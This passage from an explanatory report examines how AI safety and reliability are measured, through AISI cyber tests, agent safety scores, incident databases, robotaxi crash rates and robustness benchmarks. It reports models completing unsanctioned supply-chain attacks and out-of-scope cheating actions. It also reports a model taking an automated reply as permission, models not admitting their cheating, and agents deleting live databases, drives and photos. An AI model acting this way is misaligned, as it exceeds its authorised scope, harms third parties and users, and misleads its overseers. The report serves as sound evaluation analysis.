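AISI had deliberately allowed internet access in that test and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous hacking activity. It therefore does not estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. In September it published results from a test for similar behaviour that ran entirely in simulation. This test measured how often models completed a supply-chain attack (an attack on software that other people install and trust) when the target was outside the scope of their task.

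Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. The classifiers were again off, and the Astra version predated the public release. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation, because a model that notices signs of a simulation may behave differently.

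This test resolved part of the ambiguity in the August case. AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, and Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. But the test introduced another ambiguity, because Astra often asked for permission before attacking and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. The other two models never asked. Astra sometimes treated the reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. AISI classes the attacks as unsanctioned, but a more lenient judge might accept the reply as permission in some of the runs and report a lower rate.

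Help Net Security gives the percentages without the number of runs, so readers can't tell how precise they are. Astra's and Sol's results are consistent with 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each, or with 140 and 30 in 480 runs each. A 95% interval for Astra's rate would be about 18% to 43% with 48 runs and about 25% to 33% with 480.

AISI had also published a broader measurement in July, on what it calls cheating in its cyber evaluations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the definition as an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action taken to achieve the task's goal. By that definition GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, in 7.8%. Sol therefore has three violation rates from the same institute in the same summer, all of them per run:

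| Measurement in 2026 | What counted | Share of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating in cyber evaluations, published in July | An attempted out-of-scope or prohibited action | 12.6% |
| Incident on the live internet, published in August | An unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | 2.9% |
| Simulation, published in September | A completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% |

The table is not reliable evidence of a trend. The July definition includes failed attempts and minor shortcuts, while the September test required a complete attack. Sol's August figure is one run in 35, so a second would have doubled it.

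AISI also reported in July that every model it had tested for cheating attempted it. This count of models depends heavily on how much testing each one gets. A model that cheats in only 1% of runs has a 95% chance of cheating at least once in 300 independent runs (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰), so the rates per run are more informative. In the same work, models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked and often had not mentioned it in their written reasoning, so a tester who counted only the cheating that models admitted to would report too low a rate.

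Sometimes testers treat the same conduct as a flaw in the test. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public table of results for agents, found many cases in which an agent had gone straight to a website that held the answers to its test questions. The Princeton team blocked the sites and corrected the set-up. If the testers had forbidden such searches, each one would have counted as an attempt to cheat under AISI's definition.

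Two models can rank differently under different test conditions. On the internal coding tasks in the system card, Astra drew less than half as many serious flags as Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office settings. In AISI's simulation, however, the share of runs in which Astra completed attacks was 4.6 times Sol's. These results are compatible because a model can behave better in routine work and worse when it faces a difficult hacking task without its usual safeguards. The results on ordinary tasks are more useful to a company choosing a coding assistant, while the 29.2% figure is more relevant to a laboratory about to give the model a hacking exercise.

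### Putting severity into the score

Rabanser and colleagues score compliance and harm separately and also combine them in a single safety score. They tested it on the GAIA benchmark, which has 165 general-assistant tasks involving web browsing and files, and on the airline tasks of a second benchmark, τ-bench. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so they kept only the 26 verified ones. Each agent attempted each task five times. The February 2026 preprint covered 14 models, and the ICML conference version covers 15, including newer models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

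A language model judge checks the record of each task against a list of constraints. The four constraints for τ-bench require the agent to make no unauthorised changes, charge and refund the correct amounts, verify the customer's identity, and resist attempts to get around the airline's policy. The judge rates each violation as low (weight 0.25), medium (0.5) or high (1). Princeton's *Methodology* specifies that a task with several violations takes the weight of the worst one, so a task with one high violation counts the same as a task with five high violations.

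Two component scores follow. Compliance is the share of tasks with no violation. The harm score is 1 minus the average weight among the tasks that did have one, so a higher number means milder violations. The safety score combines them:

$$\text{safety score}=1-\underbrace{(1-\text{compliance})}_{\text{probability of a violation}}\times\underbrace{(1-\text{harm score})}_{\text{mean severity of violating tasks}}$$

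Suppose two agents each attempt 1,000 tasks and commit at most one violation per task. Agent A commits 16 low-severity violations and 4 high-severity ones. Agent B commits 8 violations, all high-severity.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a violation | 20/1,000 = 0.020 | 8/1,000 = 0.008 |
| Compliance | 0.980 | 0.992 |
| Mean severity | (16 × 0.25 + 4 × 1)/20 = 0.4 | (8 × 1)/8 = 1 |
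| Harm score | 0.6 | 0 |
| Safety score | 1 − 0.020 × 0.4 = 0.992 | 1 − 0.008 × 1 = 0.992 |

B scores better on compliance, A scores better on harm, and they tie on the safety score. Multiplying the probability by the mean severity cancels the number of violating tasks, which leaves the sum of all the weights divided by the number of tasks. The agents tie because their weights both sum to 8, with one high violation counting as much as four low ones.

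If a high violation is more than four times as bad as a low one, A is safer. Suppose a low violation costs the airline $50 and a high one costs $6,000. A's violations then cost 16 × $50 + 4 × $6,000 = $24,800, and B's cost 8 × $6,000 = $48,000, almost twice as much. If a high violation were only twice as bad as a low one, B would be safer. The formula doesn't determine the right ratio for a given business, so an evaluator should publish the number of violations at each level next to the score.

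The harm score can also fall when an agent improves. If A's developers eliminated all 16 low violations and left the 4 high ones, compliance would rise from 0.980 to 0.996 and the safety score from 0.992 to 0.996. But the harm score would drop from 0.6 to 0, because only high violations would remain in the average.

### What the scores showed

Rabanser and colleagues found markedly lower violation rates in recent models, with the best compliance from each provider's most capable model. On τ-bench, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. Such an error is a performance failure as well as a constraint violation, so part of the improvement in compliance may reflect better arithmetic. Almost all agents also scored higher on safety with the 26 verified tasks than with the full set of 50, which suggests that some apparent violations came from faults in the tasks.

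In the Princeton tracker, compliance ranges from 0.67 to 0.99 across the 15 agents, but all except one have a combined safety score of at least 0.90. Scores this close to 1 make differences look small. For example, an agent that scores 0.96 has twice the severity-weighted violations of one that scores 0.98.

Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity and high-severity ones as rare. They are rare as a share of all tasks, but less so among the tasks with violations. Ten of the 15 agents in the tracker have harm scores of 0.50 or lower, so their violating tasks have an average weight of at least 0.5, the weight of a medium violation. The lowest harm score is 0.39, which corresponds to an average weight of 0.61. To reach that average, at least 22% of that agent's violating tasks must be rated high, even if all the others are medium. The same agent's compliance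 is 0.93, so high-severity violations still occur in only a small share of its tasks.

One agent's harm score of 0.88 probably reflects the convention that agents with no violations receive a score of 1. Any violation should keep the score at or below 0.75, since even the mildest has a weight of 0.25. But an agent with no violations on one benchmark and only low-severity violations on the other would average (1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.875. The 0.88 therefore does not measure how mild the agent's violations typically were.

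The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. It excludes safety because an average could obscure rare but severe harm. Rabanser and colleagues instead treat safety as a hard constraint, so good results elsewhere can't offset any deterioration in it. In the Princeton methodology, safety concerns broken rules, while the other dimensions concern how reliably an agent performs its tasks.

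Averaging safety with other scores could conceal serious violations. The top agent on the tracker scores 0.82 for consistency, 0.84 for predictability and 0.94 for robustness, for an overall score of 0.867. If the agent committed a high-severity violation in one task out of ten, its safety score would be 0.90, and including that in the average would raise its overall score to 0.875.

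## What can counts of reported incidents show?

A tester who runs 200 tasks knows the denominator of the violation rate. Once a product is on sale, often only its maker knows how much people use it, and the public sees only reported failures. Several organisations collect these reports, and their totals are rising quickly. The AI Incident Database (AIID), an open collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, had fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022. Stanford HAI reports that the AIID had 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025.

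The number of reported incidents rose 55% in one year. This doesn't mean that AI systems did 55% more harm or that using one became more dangerous, because the total also depends on which events people report and record.

### How an event becomes an entry

Suppose a fraudster phones a woman using a synthetic copy of her daughter's voice. For the call to be counted in an incident database, the woman has to realise the voice was synthetic and tell someone, and a news outlet has to publish the story. A reader then has to submit the article to the database, or an editor has to find it. The editor checks whether the database already contains the event, and a person or a program classifies it as fraud.

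Incident databases miss many events. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database (AIID), told TIME that journalists cover only a subset of incidents and that not all of those reach the database (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). He also attributes part of the recent rise in reported incidents to closer media scrutiny of AI. Selection was even narrower for the earliest entries. A research assistant started from links that two researchers had gathered, then searched Google and opened promising results from the first three pages. AIID's *Initial Collection Methodology* therefore describes the contents as "public incidents", not as all the incidents known in the industry.

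Companies could fill many of the gaps, since they have the engineers and the operating records, but they seldom do. McGregor, who founded the AIID, attributes this in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) to the risk that a frank written account of a harm could help a plaintiff's lawyer. The AIID has also tried recording developers' responses to incidents, but *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) found very few official ones.

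Merging duplicate reports greatly reduces the total. When *From Incidents to Insights* analysed the database, it held 962 incidents drawn from 4,743 reports, or about five reports per incident. Even after merging, entries vary widely in scale. One entry covers Discord's automated moderation, which reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, while another covers a scam in which a Florida couple received a fake picture of their missing puppy.

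### Three trackers and two collections

The AIID, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor and the MIT AI Incident Tracker all publish charts of AI incidents. The MIT tracker reuses the AIID's entries, so a rise in its chart does not confirm a rise in the AIID's.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT AI Incident Tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Events with actual harm or a near miss | Events in the news with actual harm ("incidents") or plausible harm ("hazards") | Entries in the AI Incident Database |
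| Source of reports | Public submissions and editors' searches | An automated feed of over 150,000 news articles a day | The AI Incident Database |
| Who classifies | Human editors | Language models | A language model |
| Latest total | 362 incidents for 2025 | 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326 a month | 1,600 incidents classified in all |

The OECD monitor found more incidents in one month than the AIID has for a year. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, a small language model discards the unrelated groups, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents or hazards. The models also label each article, and the event takes the label that most of its articles receive. For example, an event first labeled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles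 describe a hazard.

The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. According to the OECD, later articles are likely to become a separate event, so a lawsuit filed months after an accident could add a second entry. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem when they searched the monitor for US cases of chatbots and self-harm. They found 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and articles about a general problem rather than a particular event, three individual cases remained.

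The MIT tracker has a different weakness in the reliability of its labels. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts rated the severity of harm in ten AIID incidents. Their agreement was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models agreed at least that well with the ratings the experts later settled on together, but 0.31 is a low standard and ten incidents are a small sample. The team also refined its instructions to the models on the same ten incidents, so it plans to check the instructions on a separate set. For now, a chart of "severe" incidents depends heavily on one model's ratings of news reports.

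### A quarter's worth of new entries

The AIID's *AI Incident Roundup* of August 2026 (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 new entries for May, June and July, 36% more than the 109 that Atherton's May 2026 roundup listed for the previous three months. But only 56 of the 148 events are dated May, June or July 2026. Another 88 happened earlier, and four have no date. One of the earlier events is an allegedly wrongful arrest in June 2021, after police relied on a facial-recognition lead.

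Fifteen of the entries are from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around the country's election, and he searched back through the local press to see what the record would look like with the earlier cases that foreign media had ignored. Fourteen of the fifteen are among the 25 entries in the August list's category for political influence, so more than half of that category comes from one country that an editor chose to search. The closest category in the May list had 16 entries, and a reader who didn't know about the search might think political manipulation had risen by more than half between the two lists.

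Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a sign of how common a harm was in one country, at one company or within the three months. The list also has clusters of robotaxi incidents and older chatbot cases, which partly reflect what he was researching at the time. The May list also partly reflects his research, since he had been searching Balkan news sources for missed cases.

These searches make the record more complete, but they also keep changing the totals for past years. Of the August entries, 41 describe events dated 2025. Stanford HAI's chart of annual totals evidently groups incidents by the date of the event, since it begins in 2012, eight years before the database opened. If so, these 41 entries alone would raise the 2025 total from 362 to 403.

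The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* defines reporting lag as the time from an incident to the first published report about it. A second delay follows before an editor creates the entry. For the 2021 arrest, the two delays totaled almost five years. Such delays make the count for the most recent year too low. Suppose 400 events from each of two years will eventually enter a database. If editors have recorded 90% of the first year's events and 60% of the second's, the counts are 360 and 240, which is a fall of a third even though both years will eventually have the same total.

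### Exposure, rate and recording

A count of incidents is the product of three quantities:

$$\text{observed count}=\text{exposure}\times\text{true rate}\times\text{probability of being recorded}$$

The true rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. In the following example, a product becomes safer while its incident count doubles:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
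| Exposure (uses) | 100 million | 200 million | × 2 |
| True rate (harmful events per million uses) | 50 | 40 | × 0.8 |
| Harmful events | 5,000 | 8,000 | × 1.6 |
| Probability of being recorded | 2% | 2.5% | × 1.25 |
| Observed count | 100 | 200 | × 2 |

A reader who sees only the bottom row can't work out the others from it. The count would also double if the true rate doubled while exposure and recording stayed the same. And it can stay flat while a product gets more dangerous, for example if the rate doubles but journalists lose interest and record half as large a share of incidents.

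Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the factors for one kind of harm. They estimated that US users had 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. By their estimate, the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the rate of harm fell from 60% to 33%. The AIID had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold increase. On these figures, the number of conversations tripled, the rate of harm fell to 0.56 of its earlier value, and recording changed the most, with 3.6 times as many entries per harmful conversation (3 × 0.56 × 3.6 = 6).

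The estimates are rough. Nearly all of them start from OpenAI's statements about ChatGPT, which Mengesha and colleagues extended to every other chatbot. The 60% share of bad responses comes from conversations that OpenAI described as challenging, so it may be too high for ordinary ones. Allowing for errors of about a factor of two in the harm figures and 1.5 in exposure, Mengesha and colleagues gave a 59% probability that exposure rose and the rate fell, a 10% probability that the rate rose, and a 32% probability that the change was too small to classify. By their estimates, more people were also harmed in 2025 (4 million) than in 2024 (2.4 million), even if each conversation became safer.

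For deliberate misuse, even an estimate like this may be impossible, because attackers don't disclose how often they try and most failed attempts go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for either cyberattacks or deepfake scams. Scams and impersonation are the largest category in the August list, with 27 of the 148 entries, and also one of the hardest to turn into a rate.

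Percentages of the total have the same problem. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the share of incidents it attributes to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. Incidents involving generated video, voice and images grew sharply over the same period and now make up about half of the total, so the share could have fallen without any progress in robustness. If a database had 40 robustness failures among 100 incidents in one year and 80 among 360 in a later one, their share would fall from 40% to 22% even though their number doubled. The OECD carefully presents the themes in its monitor as shares of media coverage.

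### Crashes per million miles

Road vehicles are the main exception to all this, because their exposure is easy to measure. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service in several US cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It publishes its crash rates next to a human benchmark, which it builds from police-reported crashes and state figures for miles travelled. The rates below are crashes per million miles, regardless of who was at fault:

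| Severity level | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle (or the human driver's) | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The levels overlap, so the rows don't add up to a total. In the last row, Waymo's figures work out at about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes the exact rate is uncertain, but a 95% interval runs only from about 0.002 to 0.03 per million miles, well below the benchmark. (Deaths on their own are rarer still, and a low death rate would take far more miles to establish.)

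Waymo's cars may drive on easier roads than the average human driver does. Location has a large effect on crash rates. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A fleet that drove exactly like the average human would have a rate of 4.33 if it split its miles equally between the two cities, and 2.90 if it drove 80% of them in Phoenix. Waymo adjusts for this by leaving freeways out of the benchmark and giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This removes the most obvious distortion, but the weights come from a model and can't account for every difference between trips.

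Under-reporting makes crash counts for human drivers too low. Robotaxi operators must report any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. Human drivers often don't call the police after such minor collisions. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Waymo therefore concentrates on crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, and raises the human injury rate to account for the unreported 32%.

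Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate even without this correction. If 3.77 includes the missing 32%, the reported human rate was about 3.77 × 0.68 = 2.56, and Waymo's 0.67 is 74% lower. The correction could favour Waymo, and it uses a national estimate that may not fit these cities, as Waymo acknowledges. Waymo makes no correction for airbag deployments and serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

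Waymo's serious-injury figure may be too low because it includes a crash only when a police report confirms the severity. If the report hasn't arrived, Waymo marks the severity as unknown. Three more confirmed cases would double the rate to 0.02, which would still be about a tenth of the benchmark.

All of this is Waymo's own analysis, but outsiders can check much of it because NHTSA publishes the crash reports and Waymo lists which ones it placed at each severity level. An earlier version of the comparison, covering 56.7 million miles, appeared in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). However, Waymo presents its data hub as voluntary, and without the mileage the public would have only crash reports, whose number would grow every year as the fleet expanded.

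### What companies must report

European and Californian law now require some AI companies to report incidents to the authorities. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes some AI used in hiring and in medical devices. Article 55 covers the makers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Both articles concern serious incidents, which the Act defines as events that lead to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Mengesha and colleagues argue that this definition leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

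The duties under Article 55 have applied since August 2025. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), reports that the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, so Article 73 is unlikely to produce many reports before those dates.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to a few developers of the most advanced models. Mengesha and colleagues summarise it as covering catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model. New York will have a similar law from 2027. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports of AI incidents specifically. According to McGregor, H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June, would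 open a path to federal reporting.

An airline whose agent paid an unapproved refund of $6,000 would almost certainly not have to report it under any of these laws. The incident duties also require companies to report only the incidents, not the millions of uses in which nothing went wrong, so the reports lack the denominator needed to calculate a rate. Article 72 of the EU Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to gather data on how their products perform after sale, which could include usage. But the Act sets no method for analysing the data, and no authority has to combine or publish the incident reports, so the public could not calculate a rate even if every company complied.

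### What an incident can establish without a denominator

A recorded incident is evidence that a kind of failure exists, provided the report is true. Many titles in the AI Incident Database (AIID) contain "reportedly" or "allegedly" because nobody has settled the facts. Once an editor has confirmed the events and removed duplicates, the count is also a minimum for the true number of harms.

Descriptions of incidents are often more useful than the totals. Atherton's May list includes a coding agent that reportedly deleted a company's live database while working on a task in its test environment. Another agent reportedly erased a user's entire D: drive when it was supposed to clear one project's temporary files, and a third allegedly deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos while tidying a desktop. In all three cases, the agent had a small job and enough access to do damage far beyond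 it. A buyer can't learn from three entries how often this happens, but a tester can use them to decide what constraint to write, such as a ban on deleting anything outside a named folder, and what kind of task to run a thousand times to get a rate.

Incident reports can also reveal failures that an established rate leaves out. In March 2026, a Waymo car reportedly blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. No collision was reported, so the event wouldn't appear in the crash table, however many miles the company drove. In June, a driverless Zoox car reportedly entered a fire scene hidden by smoke. A recall over the detection of heavy smoke followed, although nobody had worked out how many such scenes Zoox's cars had passed safely.

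## How is the loss of performance under changed conditions measured?

Developers usually test a system under the original conditions, test it again with smoke, blur, typing errors or a failing sensor added, and compare the two results. They add these conditions themselves because they can't wait, for example, for a hundred real fires to find out how well a robotaxi recognises smoke. There are several ways to compare the results, and they can give different answers about which of two systems is more robust.

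### Four scores from two measurements

Let P₀ be clean performance and P₁ performance under perturbation, both as the share of correct answers. P₁ is a score in its own right. The other three common scores combine it with P₀:

$$\text{difference}=P_0-P_1\qquad \text{ratio}=\frac{P_1}{P_0}\qquad \text{error growth}=\frac{1-P_1}{1-P_0}$$

For example, model A might correctly name the object in 95% of clear photos and 80% of foggy ones, while model B might do so in 70% of clear photos and 62% of foggy ones.

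| Score | Model A | Model B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance under perturbation | 80% | 62% | A |
| Difference | 15 points | 8 points | B |
| Ratio | 80/95 = 0.84 | 62/70 = 0.89 | B |
| Error growth | 20/5 = 4 times | 38/30 = 1.27 times | B |

A is the better choice for classifying foggy photos, because it makes 2,000 errors in 10,000 while B makes 3,800. B has the better difference and ratio partly because it already makes 3,000 errors on clear photos. A program that gave the same answer to every photo would have a difference of zero and a ratio of 1 in any weather. The difference is more useful to A's developers, because it shows that fog causes 1,500 of A's 2,000 errors. Fog accounts for only 800 of B's 3,800, so B's developers should probably work on clear photos first.

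The difference and the ratio can also rank two models differently. A model that falls from 90% to 75% loses more percentage points than one that falls from 40% to 30%, but it keeps 0.83 of its clean performance, while the other keeps only 0.75.

Error growth is the most sensitive of the scores when clean performance is close to 100%. If a model falls from 99% to 97%, it loses 2 points and keeps 0.98 of its performance, but its errors triple, and so does the work of correcting them. That factor of three is uncertain, though. With 1,000 clean photos, the 1% error rate comes from only ten errors, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Even if the 3% were exact, the true factor could be between about 1.7 and 6.

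### ImageNet-C and its reference model

Many later tests follow the pattern that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) set in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They started with ImageNet, a collection of photos that a model must sort into 1,000 categories, and made damaged copies of its test photos. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, contains 75 versions of the test set, covering 15 kinds of corruption, including camera noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity each.

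Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog often obscures an object more than a change in brightness does, for example. To put them on a more equal footing, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012. If E is the error rate of model f under corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

$$\text{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

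The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 results, so AlexNet has an mCE of 100% and lower is better. The relative corruption error subtracts each model's clean error rate before dividing, and therefore compares how much the two models lose:

$$\text{relative CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{f}_{s,c}-E^{f}_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

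Suppose AlexNet misclassifies 44% of clean photos and an average of 80% across the five levels of fog, while a newer model misclassifies 24% and 60%. The newer model's corruption error is 60/80 = 75%, because it makes a quarter fewer errors than AlexNet in fog. Its relative corruption error is 36/36 = 100%, because fog raises both models' error rates by 36 percentage points.

The published results for ResNet-50, a widely used network, are close to this pattern:

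| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0% | 62.2% | 80.1% |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell by almost a quarter while the relative mCE rose slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the progress came mostly from better accuracy and that robustness in itself had "barely changed". That conclusion doesn't extend to the last three networks in the table, which lose less performance on damaged photos than AlexNet does. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean photos but fewer on damaged ones, so better clean accuracy can't explain its advantage.

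The choice of baseline for the mCE can change which model ranks first. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline could replace AlexNet, including one that is always wrong, which would make the mCE a plain average of error rates. Suppose AlexNet's error rate is 80% in fog and 50% under changed brightness. Model X has error rates of 60% and 10%, and model Y has 50% and 18%. Y has the lower plain average, 34% against 35%. After division by AlexNet's error rates, X has the lower score, 47.5% against 49.3%, because its advantage is under changed brightness, where AlexNet's lower error rate gives differences between models more weight.

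*CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both the plain average and the mCE, which lets readers check for this. It also notes that researchers have processed the ImageNet-C images in slightly different ways, so two published mCEs are comparable only if they used the same image processing and AlexNet figures.

The relative score has another weakness: a small difference between models under a mild corruption can count as much as a large difference under a severe one. If AlexNet loses 4 points and a newer model loses 6, the relative corruption error is 150%. This raises the average as much as if AlexNet lost 36 points in fog and the newer model lost 54.

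Calculating any of these scores requires knowing the right answers. A companion test, ImageNet-P, instead checks whether a model's answer stays the same while a photo changes slightly from frame to frame. The flip probability is the share of neighbouring frame pairs between which the answer changes. A sequence of 31 frames has 30 such pairs, so three changes give a flip probability of 10%. ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, had a flip probability of 15.6% when only the scale changed gradually.

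Flip probability can reveal instability that accuracy doesn't measure, because a model that starts misclassifying five photos and starts classifying five others correctly has the same accuracy as before. It also needs to be read alongside accuracy, since a model that gives every frame the same label never flips. The two kinds of robustness don't always improve together. Adding batch normalisation, a common training technique, to the network VGG-19 made it more robust to the corruptions in ImageNet-C but less stable under the small changes in ImageNet-P.

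### Robustness beyond what clean accuracy predicts

Models with higher clean accuracy usually do better under changed conditions too, so a model announced as more robust may simply be more accurate on clean data. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, separate robustness from accuracy with a measure called effective robustness. They tested 204 ImageNet models, many of them on unaltered photos from a different source. One set of such photos, ImageNetV2, was an attempt to collect the ImageNet test set again by the same method.

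They first established what is normal. For 78 ordinary models, they plotted accuracy on the new photos against accuracy on the original ones and fitted a straight line. Both axes use the logit scale, ln(p/(1 − p)), on which 50% is 0, 90% is 2.2 and 99% is 4.6, because a gain of a few points is harder to achieve near 100%. If β(x) is the accuracy that the line predicts for a model with clean accuracy x, the effective robustness of model f is

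$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose the line predicts 76% for models with a clean accuracy of 95%, and 64% for models with 70%. Model A from the first example scored 80%, so its effective robustness is +4 points. Model B scored 62%, so its effective robustness is −2 points. By this measure A is more robust, although B did better on the difference, the ratio and error growth. A lost 15 points, less than the 19 typical for models with its clean accuracy, while B lost 8, more than the typical 6.

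Like MLCommons' grades for chatbots, this score depends on a reference group, so refitting the line to newer models could change A's effective robustness.

On ImageNetV2, the line fitted almost perfectly, with an r² (the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for) of 1.00. The r² was 0.95 on two other sets of photos and 0.83 on a third, whose categories matched ImageNet's less well. Most techniques for improving robustness left models on or near the line. The main exceptions were some models trained on much more data, but the more accurate of these gained only about 1 to 2 points. More data wasn't always enough, since one network trained on 300 million images fell slightly below the line.

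A model can be far above the line and still be a poor choice. Suppose an unmodified model scores 76% on the original photos and 64% on the new ones, while a modified version scores 66% and 58%. The line predicts 52% on the new photos for a model that scores 66% on the original ones, so the modified version has an effective robustness of +6 points. But it is less accurate than the unmodified model on both sets, by 10 points on the original photos and 6 points on the new ones. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the modified model's accuracy on the new photos minus the unmodified model's, or −6 points here.

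They found real cases of this in video frames that people see as nearly identical. Models trained to withstand perturbations chosen by an attacker had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one video set. But such training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks under the shift by an average of 8.5 points on the same set.

A drop in accuracy might also mean that the new photos are harder for both people and models. Taori and colleagues guard against this by using photos whose labels people have checked, and they cite an experiment in which people did about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. This explanation is harder to rule out for artificial corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the severities in ImageNet-C as ranging from "negligible to pulverizing", and no model could identify an object that the corruption has hidden.

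The linear relation between accuracy on the standard test and accuracy under changed conditions doesn't hold for every test. ImageNet-A consists of photos that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score near chance on it, and accuracy rises steeply among stronger models, so Taori and colleagues had to fit the line in two pieces. The line bends at ResNet-50's accuracy because the photos were selected using that model's errors.

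Later work gives more reasons not to assume the relation holds. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, tested vision models of several generations and found that robustness to corruption doesn't necessarily grow with the size of the model or its training data. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) compared models that predict quantities such as air pollution or a wind turbine's output from past sensor readings. They found that the ranking by clean error could differ from the ranking by error under each model's most damaging fault. Both studies used artificial damage, so they don't contradict the close fit for unaltered photos. But a team that wants to use effective robustness for anything other than unaltered photos has to check that its own models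 lie near a line.

### Faults, formats and paraphrases in tests of agents

For AI agents, Rabanser and colleagues use the ratio, with a cap at 1:

$$R=\min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy under perturbation}}{\text{clean accuracy}},\ 1\right)$$

The robustness score averages the results of three tests, each with a different kind of perturbation. In the fault test, some of the agent's tool calls time out or return an error. In the environment test, the tools work but the format changes, so that "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber" and 14:00 becomes 2:00 PM. In the prompt test, GPT-4o rewrites each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations and typos.

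Most of the 15 models scored close to 1 for faults and formats but differed widely for paraphrases. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures and then stumble over wording. The details of the test make it less surprising, because the faults were mild. The test injects a fault into 20% of calls, but according to the published code, the software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. The share of calls that end in a lasting fault is therefore

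$$0.2\times0.7\times0.5\times0.3=2.1\%$$

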